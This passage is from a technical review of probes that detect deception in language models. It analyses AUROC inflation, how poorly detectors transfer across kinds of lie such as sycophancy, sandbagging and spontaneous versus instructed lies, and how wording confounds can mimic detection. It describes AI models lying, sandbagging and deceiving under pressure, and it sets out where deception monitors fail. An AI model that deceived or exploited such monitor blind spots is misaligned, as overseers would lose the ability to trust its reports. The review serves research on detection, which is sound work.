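The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probe for each test set after seeing how all the probes scored on it. Some of the gain is therefore luck. Suppose sixteen probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70 on a test set, and the sampling error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.77 standard deviations too high, at about 0.75. Real probes tested on the same replies tend to make similar errors, so the actual inflation is probably smaller.

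A split-half test removes this inflation. The probe is chosen on one half of each set and scored on the other, so a lucky fit to the first half doesn't raise its score. The researchers still had another advantage, because they had labelled lies from the same source as the lies they wanted to detect. A developer monitoring a new model doesn't know in advance whether it will conceal things or yield to pressure, and may have no labelled examples of either.

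Natarajan and colleagues also report that their experiments on synthetic data suggest a developer who knows the type of deception in advance can reach the same ceiling. This supports the idea that developers can choose the right probe by description instead of by score. But a lie requested as an example of concealment may match a concealment prompt much more closely than the lies a model tells for its own reasons. The test sets above aren't sorted into the sixteen types, and it isn't obvious beforehand that sandbagging calls for a concealment probe.

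Running all sixteen probes at once would avoid having to guess the type of deception, and the researchers suggest combining several, but this would produce more false alarms. If each probe flags 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. To bring the total back to 1%, each probe would need a threshold that flags only about 0.06% of honest replies, so it would miss more lies. The combined false alarm rate is lower if the probes tend to flag the same honest replies, but then they probably also catch many of the same lies.

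It is also unclear why a specialised probe performs better. The sixteen pairs of prompts differ in length, vocabulary and the type of deception they describe, and the researchers acknowledge that the advantage may come from features unrelated to the type. The choice of facts in the training data accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in performance, far less than the prompts did, and the researchers concluded that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than a subject matter. But the design makes a small effect from the facts likely, because the two versions of each training example differ only in the prompt.

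### How much of the gain comes from one test set

The average gain of 0.108 comes disproportionately from MASK known facts. The ten gains add up to 1.08, and this set contributes 0.323 of that. The average gain over the other nine sets is (1.08 − 0.323) / 9 = 0.084.

Much of the pressure probe's gain on known facts comes from undoing the baseline's inversion. Anyone who can choose a probe for each set after seeing the scores could also reverse the baseline on that set, which would raise its score from 0.374 to 0.626. The pressure probe scores 0.697, which is 0.071 higher than the reversed baseline, and still puts about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

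The relative gain is even more sensitive. The paper reports it as 20.5%, and its lay summary says that the method "improved detection accuracy by 20% on average". Accuracy is a different metric from AUROC, and a reader could easily think that a probe went from being right 69% of the time to 89%. Nor is 20.5% the relative increase in average AUROC, which is 0.108 / 0.689, or 15.7%.

The 20.5% figure appears to be the average of the ten relative gains. The five sets listed individually in the table have relative gains totaling 149 percentage points. For the average to reach 20.5%, the other five would have to add about 56 more, or 11% each, which fits the 6% to 13% range the paper reports for them. An average of ratios gives most weight to the sets with the lowest baselines. Known facts alone contributes 8.6 of the 20.5 points, and without it the average relative gain is about 13%.

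This arithmetic doesn't change the finding that scores differ widely between test sets, but it shows that an average improvement can be as uninformative as an average score. For example, a specialised probe is expected to give no improvement on the convincing game, but it may turn a useless monitor into a weak one for lies told in a role.

The study is also limited to one fairly small model, mostly at one layer, and to conversations and questions in English. Its counts for harm-pressure choice, 878 honest replies and 22 deceptive ones, do not add up to the stated total of 1,136, so it is hard to judge how precise that score is. Half of the sets come from MASK, so MASK has half the weight in every average.

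### Four kinds of lie on Mistral Small

Moustafa and colleagues expected outright fabrications to be easier to detect than omissions or exaggerations. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat to the standard training data for Liars' Bench probes. DolusChat contains about 65,000 examples, split roughly equally between the three types. Their main comparison used only the fabrications, because it is often unclear what the full truth would have been when a reply omits or exaggerates something.

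They tested the probes on four Liars' Bench sets, reading the activations at two depths, 20% and 66% of the way through the network. The next table gives their results for logistic regression. The last two columns are for probes that read the activations after a follow-up question.

| Test set | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth | Recall at 66% depth | Follow-Up Probe, AUROC at 66% depth | Upper-Bound Probe, AUROC at 66% depth |
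|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

At the deeper layer, the probe catches 99% of the convincing-game lies and essentially none of the false denials of hazardous knowledge. All four recalls use the same threshold, so the probe's pooled recall is their average, weighted by each set's share of the lies. If 90% of the lies come from the convincing game and the rest are split equally between the other three sets, the pooled recall is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.033 × (0.10 + 0.76 + 0.00) = 0.92. With equal weights it is 0.46. If 90% are instead false denials of hazardous knowledge, with the rest again split equally, it is 0.06.

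The recalls also make the probe look better than it is, because Moustafa and colleagues did not limit the false positive rate. A recall of 0.99 with an AUROC of 0.84 means that the probe flagged at least 15% of the honest convincing-game replies, by the same reasoning as for harm-pressure choice in the first section. At the shallower layer, the Follow-Up Probe caught every lie in the convincing game with an AUROC of 0.54, so it flagged at least 46% of the honest replies. A threshold strict enough for live traffic would lower some of these recalls, possibly by a lot.

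Averages also hide the effect of depth. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected better results from the deeper layer. For the logistic probe, moving from the shallower layer to the deeper one raises the AUROC on gender secret from 0.40 to 0.56 and lowers it on harm-pressure choice from 0.64 to 0.31. The mean only falls from 0.49 to 0.46, so a developer who looked only at the means would think the choice of layer hardly mattered. Scores are inverted on two of the four kinds of lie at each layer, but only knowledge report is inverted at both.

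The researchers tried four alternatives to logistic regression: a difference-of-means probe; Truth2D, which is designed to separate truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negative; a probe that adds products of pairs of activations; and one that repeatedly finds a direction that predicts deception and removes it. Averaged over both layers and all four sets, the five architectures score between 0.41 and 0.48. Changing the architecture does little to help on the knowledge report, the kind of lie that the probes get most wrong, where all five score between 0.12 and 0.19 at either layer.

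The six methods other than the Upper-Bound Probe average 0.44. The overall average in the study's table is 0.51, which looks like chance, but it includes the Upper-Bound Probe, which was trained on the test sets.

Moustafa and colleagues see the low scores on the knowledge report as evidence that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. They note that the original Liars' Bench paper reported an AUROC of 0.12 on the same set with Llama 3.3 70B and a different probe, so the inversion is not specific to Mistral or DolusChat. Their explanation is less certain because, as they acknowledge, DolusChat's synthetic conversations differ from the benchmark's prompts in many ways. The wording of the replies could produce an inversion without any difference in how the model represents lying.

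In both studies, each kind of lie has its own dataset, with different prompts, topics and labelling rules, and any of these may contribute to a difference between two scores. Harm-pressure choice and the knowledge report share hazardous subject matter, and both put the model under pressure not to help, but the same probe scores 0.64 on one and 0.14 on the other at the shallower layer. MASK's known-facts and doubling-down sets both contain lies about general knowledge, and the baseline of Natarajan and colleagues scores 0.374 and 0.565 on them. A single score for "lies under pressure" would hide differences as large as many of the differences between types.

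### Can the activations distinguish these lies at all?

A low score could mean that the model's activations contain no usable sign of the lie, or that they contain one the probe has not learned to detect. The Upper-Bound Probe helps separate these explanations. It uses the same activations as the Follow-Up Probe, but Moustafa and colleagues train it on half of a test set and score it on the other half.

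At the deeper layer, this gives 1.00 on the convincing game and gender secret, 0.95 on the knowledge report and 0.82 on harm-pressure choice. The Follow-Up Probe, which differs mainly in its training data, scores 0.55, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.44 on the same four sets, in that order. So the activations can separate lies from honest replies almost perfectly on three of the four sets, but a probe trained on other data barely separates them or ranks them in the wrong order.

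The ceiling does not show that a general deception detector is achievable. Each dataset's ceiling comes from a separate probe trained on labelled examples from that dataset, and such a probe can learn anything that correlates with the labels, such as a topic the model tends to lie about. These probes also read the activations after the follow-up question, while the logistic probe reads them during the reply, so their scores are weak evidence of how clearly the lie shows up at that point.

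A second experiment used Google's Gemma 2 27B, with probes trained on all three DolusChat categories. The logistic probe scored 0.67 on the convincing game, 0.51 on gender secret, 0.48 on harm-pressure choice and 0.35 on the knowledge report. The convincing game is again the easiest and the knowledge report the hardest, though the range is less than half as wide as on Mistral. The ceilings, which come from probes trained on each set itself, are also lower, at 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 in the same order. The ceiling for harm-pressure choice is not much better than chance, so a developer would gain little from collecting more varied training data for that kind of lie.

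The replies in Liars' Bench come from four models other than Gemma 2 27B. The probes were presumably run on Gemma's activations as it processed another model's lies, with labels that depend on what that model believed. This could explain some of the drop in the ceilings, and it makes the experiment a weak test of whether the pattern holds for a model's own lies.

The Gemma experiment was designed to test sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 131,072. Researchers hope that such features correspond more closely to single concepts. Using them made almost no difference to the logistic probe, which scored 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31, no better on any set than with the ordinary activations.

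### Training on omissions, exaggerations or fabrications

Finally, Moustafa and colleagues varied the kind of lie in the training data. They trained logistic probes on Mistral's activations with no DolusChat data, with each of DolusChat's three categories alone, and with the full mixture. The test sets were the same four as before, so this experiment does not show how well a probe detects omissions or exaggerations.

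| Test set | Best training data at 20% depth | Best training data at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Gender secret | No DolusChat | No DolusChat |
| Harm-pressure choice | Fabrication | Omission |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Omission | Omission |
| Average of the four | Omission | Exaggeration |

At the shallower layer, omissions had the highest average, largely because of their strong result on the knowledge report. That result makes some sense, since a model that denies knowing something is also withholding it. Omissions came first on only one of the four sets, so someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that they are the best general training data. At the deeper layer, exaggerations had the highest average without coming first on any set.

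The full mixture never scored highest. Its average was the lowest at the shallower layer and among the lowest at the deeper layer, so adding more kinds of lie did not produce a more general probe. The mixture presumably contained only about a third as many examples of each kind, because the researchers used 1,000 DolusChat examples throughout. *Telling FIBS* also kept the total fixed and found little benefit from adding more scenario families.

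Averaging can also make an inversion worse. Suppose a difference-of-means probe is trained on three kinds of lie whose directions are at right angles to each other, and each direction has a cosine of −0.2 with the direction that separates lies from honest replies in a test set. The average of the three has a cosine of −0.2 × √3 ≈ −0.35 with that direction, so the mixed probe's ranking of the test set is more strongly inverted than that of a probe trained on any one kind. Logistic regression may not behave the same way, but on a test set like the knowledge report, where nearly every probe is inverted, more varied training data could make the results worse.

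The researchers did not test whether the differences between training conditions were statistically significant, and they tried only two depths and one architecture. Some of the conditions that rank first in the table may therefore do so by chance.

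## Do probes work on subtypes missing from their training data?

The probes in the previous section were often tested on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data, but the test sets also differed in topic and format. Researchers studying truth had already found a much simpler version of the problem, in which the training and test data differed mainly by the word "not".

### Negated statements

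A truth probe learns to separate true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, such as "Berlin is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of France" (recounted in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who knows the capital of France can judge both kinds of statement, so a probe that had learned to detect truth should have handled both.

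Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions in activation space that carry information about truth. The general direction, *g*, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, *s*, points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. So the difference between true and false statements is roughly:

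- affirmative statements: *g* + *s*
- negated statements: *g* − *s*

A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along *g* + *s* and can classify those statements perfectly. On negated statements, the gap between true and false along that direction is (*g* + *s*)·(*g* − *s*), which equals the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *s*. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *s* is longer, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones on average.

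Training on equal numbers of both kinds solves the problem, because *s* cancels out and the probe points along *g*. Bürger and colleagues report that *g* separates true from false statements well for both kinds, and that the same two directions appear in models of different families and sizes.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, doubted that negation is a general weakness of probes and suggested that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using Llama models of increasing capability. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization. Ying and colleagues call an AUROC of about 0.55 an almost complete failure, so two papers could draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

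A truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can still perform poorly on other kinds of input missing from its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes such a probe, trained without the formatting that marks the turns of a chat, and it can perform poorly in chat settings.

### The train-by-test matrix

Researchers can look for failures like these with a train-by-test matrix. Each row is a probe trained on one subtype, each column is a subtype used for testing, and each cell gives the score. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, built one for each of four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using three datasets of 2,000 examples. In the first, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. In the second, the model deceives while playing a character. The third comes from MASK. These are the AUROCs for the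 largest model, which has 27 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Every probe scores perfectly when its training and test examples come from the same dataset. The six scores for probes tested on a different dataset average 0.42. Across all four models, same-dataset scores are at least 0.98, and cross-dataset scores range from 0.147 to 0.874.

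Many headline scores come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle the examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. This stops a probe from scoring well by memorising individual examples. But with enough examples, every subtype in the test set is also in the training set, so a random split of one of Kumar's datasets gives a diagonal cell. Pooling the three datasets before splitting them doesn't help, because the probe is still tested on the kinds of lie it was trained on. A larger test set would only make the same measurement more precise.

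A leave-one-subtype-out test comes closer to testing the claim that a probe detects deception in general. Researchers train the probe on all subtypes but one, test it on the held-out subtype, and repeat until each subtype has been held out once. With seven subtypes, this gives seven scores, compared with 49 in the full matrix. The matrix shows how well a probe trained on one kind of lie detects another, while the leave-one-out test suggests how well a probe trained on several kinds would detect a new one.

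The held-out subtype also has to be kept out of every other decision about the probe. If the researchers try twenty layers and keep the one that scores best on the held-out lies, they have used those lies to build the probe. Kumar avoided this in the matrix by choosing each probe's layer using the kind of lie it was trained on.

That choice allows another explanation for the low scores, since the best layer for one kind of lie may be a poor one for another. Kumar therefore retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the test set, and reports that transfer did not improve on average. For the 27B model, the probe trained on MASK still scored only 0.298 on instructed answers. The averages are harder to interpret because Kumar's summary of this experiment gives a starting average of 0.602 for the 27B model, while the cells in the matrix average 0.42, and both should describe the same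 probes. For the 12B model, the two figures are 0.711 and 0.58.

Kumar also concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow, but the evidence for this trend is weak because it rests on one drop in one model family. The off-diagonal average, which measures average transfer, rises slightly over the three smallest models, from 0.53 to 0.55 to 0.58, then drops to 0.42 in the largest.

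The perfect diagonal scores may not reflect lying. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" instructed answers, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probe detected these answers and the real lies equally well, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in the two models Kumar checked. It was apparently detecting the instruction, or an intention the instruction produced. The MASK scenarios set up their lies differently.

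Kumar trained probes on instructed answers in plain prose and in four other styles, including pirate and robotic speech, then tested them on four new styles. The average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. But the training data already included instructed lies, and only the style was new. Good results on held-out styles do not predict how a probe will do on held-out subtypes.

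### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built a larger matrix for Llama 3.3 70B. Five of their datasets cover different kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: judgements about whether an action is wrong.

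For the first four, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write true claims and then make each one false in varied ways, so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting the word "not".

They also made a set of sycophantic lies. They first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to establish what it believed. Then they asked again, adding a short biography of a user who claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest example, the same user asks the same question but names the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lie from the honest reply by detecting agreement.

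In the last set, called expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects false statements, so the researchers label true ones as lies.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
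| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Probes transfer well between the five kinds of truth. Anyone who tested only those five, even with a full matrix, would conclude that the probes had learned truth in general. That part of the matrix may also slightly overstate transfer, because the researchers chose the layer and probe type that transferred best between the kinds of truth. They made no such choice for the sycophantic lies, which might show better transfer at another layer.

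The 0.28 comes at least partly from the labels. In the expectation-inverted set, true statements are labeled as lies. If a probe trained on this set learns anything about literal truth, it learns to give true statements high deception scores. On the ordinary sets, where the lies are false statements, it then scores true statements as more deceptive than lies. It is also debatable whether a model lies when it says something true to a user who asked for falsehoods. By Ren and colleagues' definition it does not, since the statement matches its belief. A developer who uses that definition should not want a probe to flag these replies.

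The failure on sycophancy is more worrying for monitoring, because users often state opinions to chatbots. But an expert's opinion might change what the model believes instead of making it lie, in which case a truth probe shouldn't flag the reply. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detects them well, so their activations differ clearly from those for honest replies, but this doesn't show that the model represents its new answer as false.

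Transfer also depends on the stage of training. Base models have only been trained to predict text, and developers then post-train them to behave as assistants. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers infer that post-training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space. The same pattern appeared in Qwen models only when they regularised the probes more strongly. A matrix made for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if both share a base.

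### Predicting transfer from geometry

If two probes point in similar directions, each should work on the other's data. The ordinary cosine between their weights is a poor predictor of whether they will, because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can have completely different weights along a direction in which the activations never vary, and still give the same score as each other on every reply.

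Ying and colleagues use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary. If *a* and *b* are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, then:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) × √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give the second dimension weights of opposite sign, but it varies so little that their scores are still strongly correlated.

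For each pair of datasets, the researchers measured how similar the probe trained on one was to the probe trained on the other, then checked how well that similarity predicted the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. A straight-line fit accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98) using Mahalanobis similarity and 56% using ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis version and at most 0.56 for the ordinary one.

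The close fit is less surprising given that the similarity formula is also the formula for the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on the test subtype and is almost perfect on it, so a probe with closely correlated scores must also do well. The similarity is therefore a good explanation of why transfer succeeds or fails, but a developer can't use it to predict performance on a subtype with no labelled examples, because those examples are needed to train the second probe.

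### More training on familiar lies

Detectors other than linear probes also show a gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. Fine-tuning changes how the language model processes the transcript, whereas training a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types and tested it on the other half.

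Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC on the trained lie types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, AUROC stayed at 0.70–0.75 even with longer training, only slightly above that of the same models with a prompt and no fine-tuning. Training on a wider range of lie types didn't improve transfer either.

Detection performance depended heavily on how different the held-out lies were from the training lies. A detector trained on other types of lie almost completely failed to detect sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be unable to do something. But a detector trained on false claims of inability in tasks involving ASCII text did well on chess games in which the model deliberately played badly. A researcher who held out the chess games but kept the ASCII tasks in the training data could therefore report success on an unseen dataset, even though the detector would have failed if all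 the sandbagging had been held out.

The lies may not have been hard to detect, since Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when prompted, without fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues think their fine-tuned detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as a pattern of agreement with the user. Noisy labels could also have lowered the held-out scores, but a detector that reached 0.95 on the trained types had clearly learned something consistent from labels made the same way.

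*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* found a similar gap using small neural networks as probes. The probes read activations from up to six depths of a language model, along with the text and word probabilities of its reply, and were trained on the instructed-deception set from Liars' Bench. The split was stricter than a random one because no factual statement appeared in both the training and test data. With the most data and the fullest access to the model, the probes averaged 0.99 on new statements of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench.

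The drop varied widely. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score was 0.18 lower on the convincing game than on instructed deception, and 0.49 lower on harm-pressure choice, where the probe was at chance. As with the probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the convincing game may have been the easiest because its prompts, like the training prompts, can tell the model to lie. The average of 0.67 covers different kinds of lies for different models, because only Llama had data for all three kinds and Gemma had data only for the convincing game.

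Training on more examples of the same kind of lie sometimes made transfer worse. Scores on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then fell slightly, while the score on instructed deception kept rising. From the smallest training set to the largest, the average drop on new kinds of lie was 0.015–0.028, depending on how much of the model the probe could read. This drop matters little in itself, but a developer who keeps adding data until the in-distribution score stops improving could end up with a worse general detector. More data did help in some cases, such as harm-pressure choice on Qwen.

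*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a possible explanation. It breaks activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and finds that the components a probe weights heavily seem to encode surface features of its training data. The researchers had a language model look at examples with extreme values on each component and judge whether the component represented deception in a way that would transfer. Probes restricted to the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between ordinary and best-case probes on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. So some of the information that transfers was already available, but ordinary training did not select it.

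### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Most training examples contain an instruction to lie, but a monitor is mainly needed for lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between these two kinds of lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous set, the prompt only gave the model a reason to deceive. One such prompt asked the model to compile a factory's safety logs and mentioned that reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines.

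Luikham trained one group of probes to separate honest replies from deceptive ones, and another to label each reply as fabrication, omission or honest. Both sets contained fabrications and omissions, so only the setting was new to the probes, not the subtypes.

| Trained on → tested on | Honest or deceptive (balanced accuracy) | Fabrications labelled correctly | Omissions labelled correctly | Honest replies labelled correctly |
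|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.940 |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.771 | 0.945 |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.164 | 0.393 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the two-way probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous deception, but the three-way probe correctly labels only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

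A probe can mislabel the type of a lie and still detect that it is a lie. Suppose a three-way probe labels 16 of 100 fabrications correctly. If it labels the other 84 as omissions, it has still classified every reply as deceptive and would work well as an alarm. If it labels them as honest, it has missed 84 lies. Its accuracy on fabrications is 16% in both cases. The paper does not report which wrong labels the probe gave, so the probe could have classified anywhere from 16% to 100% of spontaneous fabrications as deceptive, and anywhere from 39% to 100% of omissions.

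The two-way result can't settle this, because the probes were trained on different activations. The two-way probe in the last row was trained on the last token of the prompt, and Luikham then applied it to the tokens of the reply. The three-way probe used the reply for both training and testing. Its 0.995 on honest replies suggests that it may have been biased towards the label "honest", which would mean that many of its errors were missed lies. But a probe that only confused fabrications with omissions could produce the same figure.

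The three accuracies in the last row average 0.52, above the 0.33 expected from guessing among three labels, but the probe classifies fabrications correctly about half as often as guessing would.

The 0.893 is also somewhat optimistic for a developer with no examples of spontaneous deception, because Luikham reports the layer and token position that worked best. In one run, instructed probes trained at the last prompt token scored 0.500 on spontaneous deception at layers 20 and 25, and 0.873 at layer 35. The instructed data gives little help in choosing a layer, because probes that read the reply scored 1.000 on it at all five layers tested. Averaged over three runs at layer 35, the two-way probe detected 82% of the deceptive replies and classified 96.5% of the honest ones correctly. Luikham does not split the missed 18% into fabrications and omissions.

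Transfer works better in the other direction. Probes trained on spontaneous deception score 0.980 on instructed deception, even though the deception directions for the two settings have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. The difference in labeling may also explain the result. A language model judged each spontaneous reply individually, while the instructed replies got their labels from the prompt, and the less regular labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of the setting. Reporting a single transfer score for a pair of subtypes would be misleading without stating which one the probe was trained on.

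### What joint training shows

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together. It did about as well on each kind as the best single-type probe, even on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Failed transfer between subtypes therefore does not rule out a universal probe, although Kumar concludes that it does. Transfer can fail because each probe relied on features specific to its own data, even when another direction works for both subtypes. For example, a probe trained on affirmative statements can be useless on negated ones even though *g* works for both.

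The joint probe does well on both ordinary statements and the expectation-inverted set, so it has to give high deception scores to false statements in the first and true statements in the second. A single linear probe can't do this by relying on literal truth. It must give more weight to something that reverses with the prompt, perhaps whether a statement is what the user would expect. Such a probe may be useful for monitoring, but it is not quite the truth detector that the results on the five kinds of truth seemed to show.

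A probe can do well on every subtype it was trained on even if the subtypes have nothing in common. Suppose seven kinds of lie each differ from honest replies by eight standard deviations along their own direction, the seven directions are at right angles to each other, and the variance is equal in every direction. A probe that adds up the seven directions separates each kind from the honest replies by 8 / √7 = 3.0 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. On an eighth kind of lie, whose direction is at right angles to the other seven, the gap is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. The activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, so there is room for many unrelated directions.

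The transfer between the five kinds of truth shows that real subtypes overlap more than this. Ying and colleagues found evidence of partial overlap when they removed information about one kind of truth from the activations and retrained the probes. The new probes still worked on the kind they were trained on and on some others, but failed on the rest. An optimisation fitted to these results attributed most of the shared information to directions that were each common to three to six kinds. After removing the directions common to many kinds, the researchers could also train probes that did well on one kind and were near chance on the others. Testing on a random split of that one kind would not distinguish such a probe from a general one.

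They scored the joint probe by five-fold cross-validation, randomly dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other four. Every subtype appears in all five parts, so the probe was never tested on a subtype missing from its training data. The result shows that one probe can cover the subtypes it was trained on, but it provides no evidence about new ones.

Ying and colleagues' tests on three existing datasets, covering insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lies, may be an exception. If the joint probe was not trained on these datasets, its good results on them count as a real test of transfer. The paper is unclear on this point. Its summary of the probe's design lists only the truth, sycophancy and expectation-inverted sets as training data, but a later experiment also trains on the other three. Even probes trained on a single kind of truth transferred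 to some of these three datasets, so the wider training may have contributed little to the joint probe's success.

Researchers still disagree about whether wider training helps with new subtypes. Hopkins and colleagues saw no benefit from it, and Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing three kinds of lie did not help their probes. But Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised well. Both sets of findings could be right, because with forty datasets it is much more likely that one resembles the new task, and tasks about factual truth probably resemble one another more than sycophancy resembles sandbagging. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, but warn that a broadly trained detector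 may still miss new types of deception.

A leave-one-out test would provide better evidence than joint training, but the evidence would still be limited if there were few subtypes. If a probe did well on each of seven subtypes when that subtype was left out of training, the same method could still fail on 35% of all kinds of deception. Even if the seven were a random sample, a method with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of succeeding on all of them. The subtypes that researchers test are not a random sample. Kumar planned to include sandbagging and Luikham planned to include misleading statements that are technically true, but both dropped them because the models produced too few usable examples.

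## Can a high score on one subtype come from wording alone?

The score for a single subtype can mislead too. In the harm-pressure knowledge report dataset from Liars' Bench, a model says whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Al Zami and colleagues report that 125 of the 139 lies in the Llama 3.3 70B version deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies.

Suppose a detector gives every denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is:

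½ × (1 + share of lies that are denials − share of honest replies that are denials) = ½ × (1 + 125/139 − 135/2,000) = 0.916

This detector doesn't use activations and can't distinguish false denials from true ones. The best activation-based detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at layer 40, the middle of the network, score 0.91 to 0.94 on the same set, so those scores are not evidence that they detect lying.

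### Breaking down the honest replies

The set contains 139 × 2,000 = 278,000 pairs of one lie and one honest reply. Only 125 × 135 = 16,875 of them, or 6%, compare a false denial with a true one. A detector that went from guessing on those pairs to ranking them all correctly would raise its overall AUROC by 0.03. Most of the other pairs compare a false denial with an honest claim to know the answer, which a detector can rank correctly from the wording alone.

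The problem is easier to see at a fixed threshold. The next table shows how one detector, the knowledge-denial contrast, performs at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 139 | 88% |
| Honest denials of knowledge | 135 | 95% |
| Honest claims of knowledge | 1,865 | 0% |
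| All honest replies | 2,000 | 6% |

The detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.910, but it flags honest denials slightly more often than lies. The overall false positive rate is low only because honest denials are rare in this set. A developer who used the detector as a monitor would get a false alarm almost every time the model truthfully said it didn't know something.

Checking whether a high score on one subtype comes from wording alone requires splitting the honest replies by subtype, as well as the lies. Each subtype needs matched negatives, which are honest replies from the same setting, with the same wording where possible.

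### Comparing identical replies

Al Zami and colleagues therefore tested their detectors on two parts of the set, which they call slices. The identical-text slice contains only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these are lies and 112 are honest. The denials slice contains every reply that denies knowledge, however the model phrases it.

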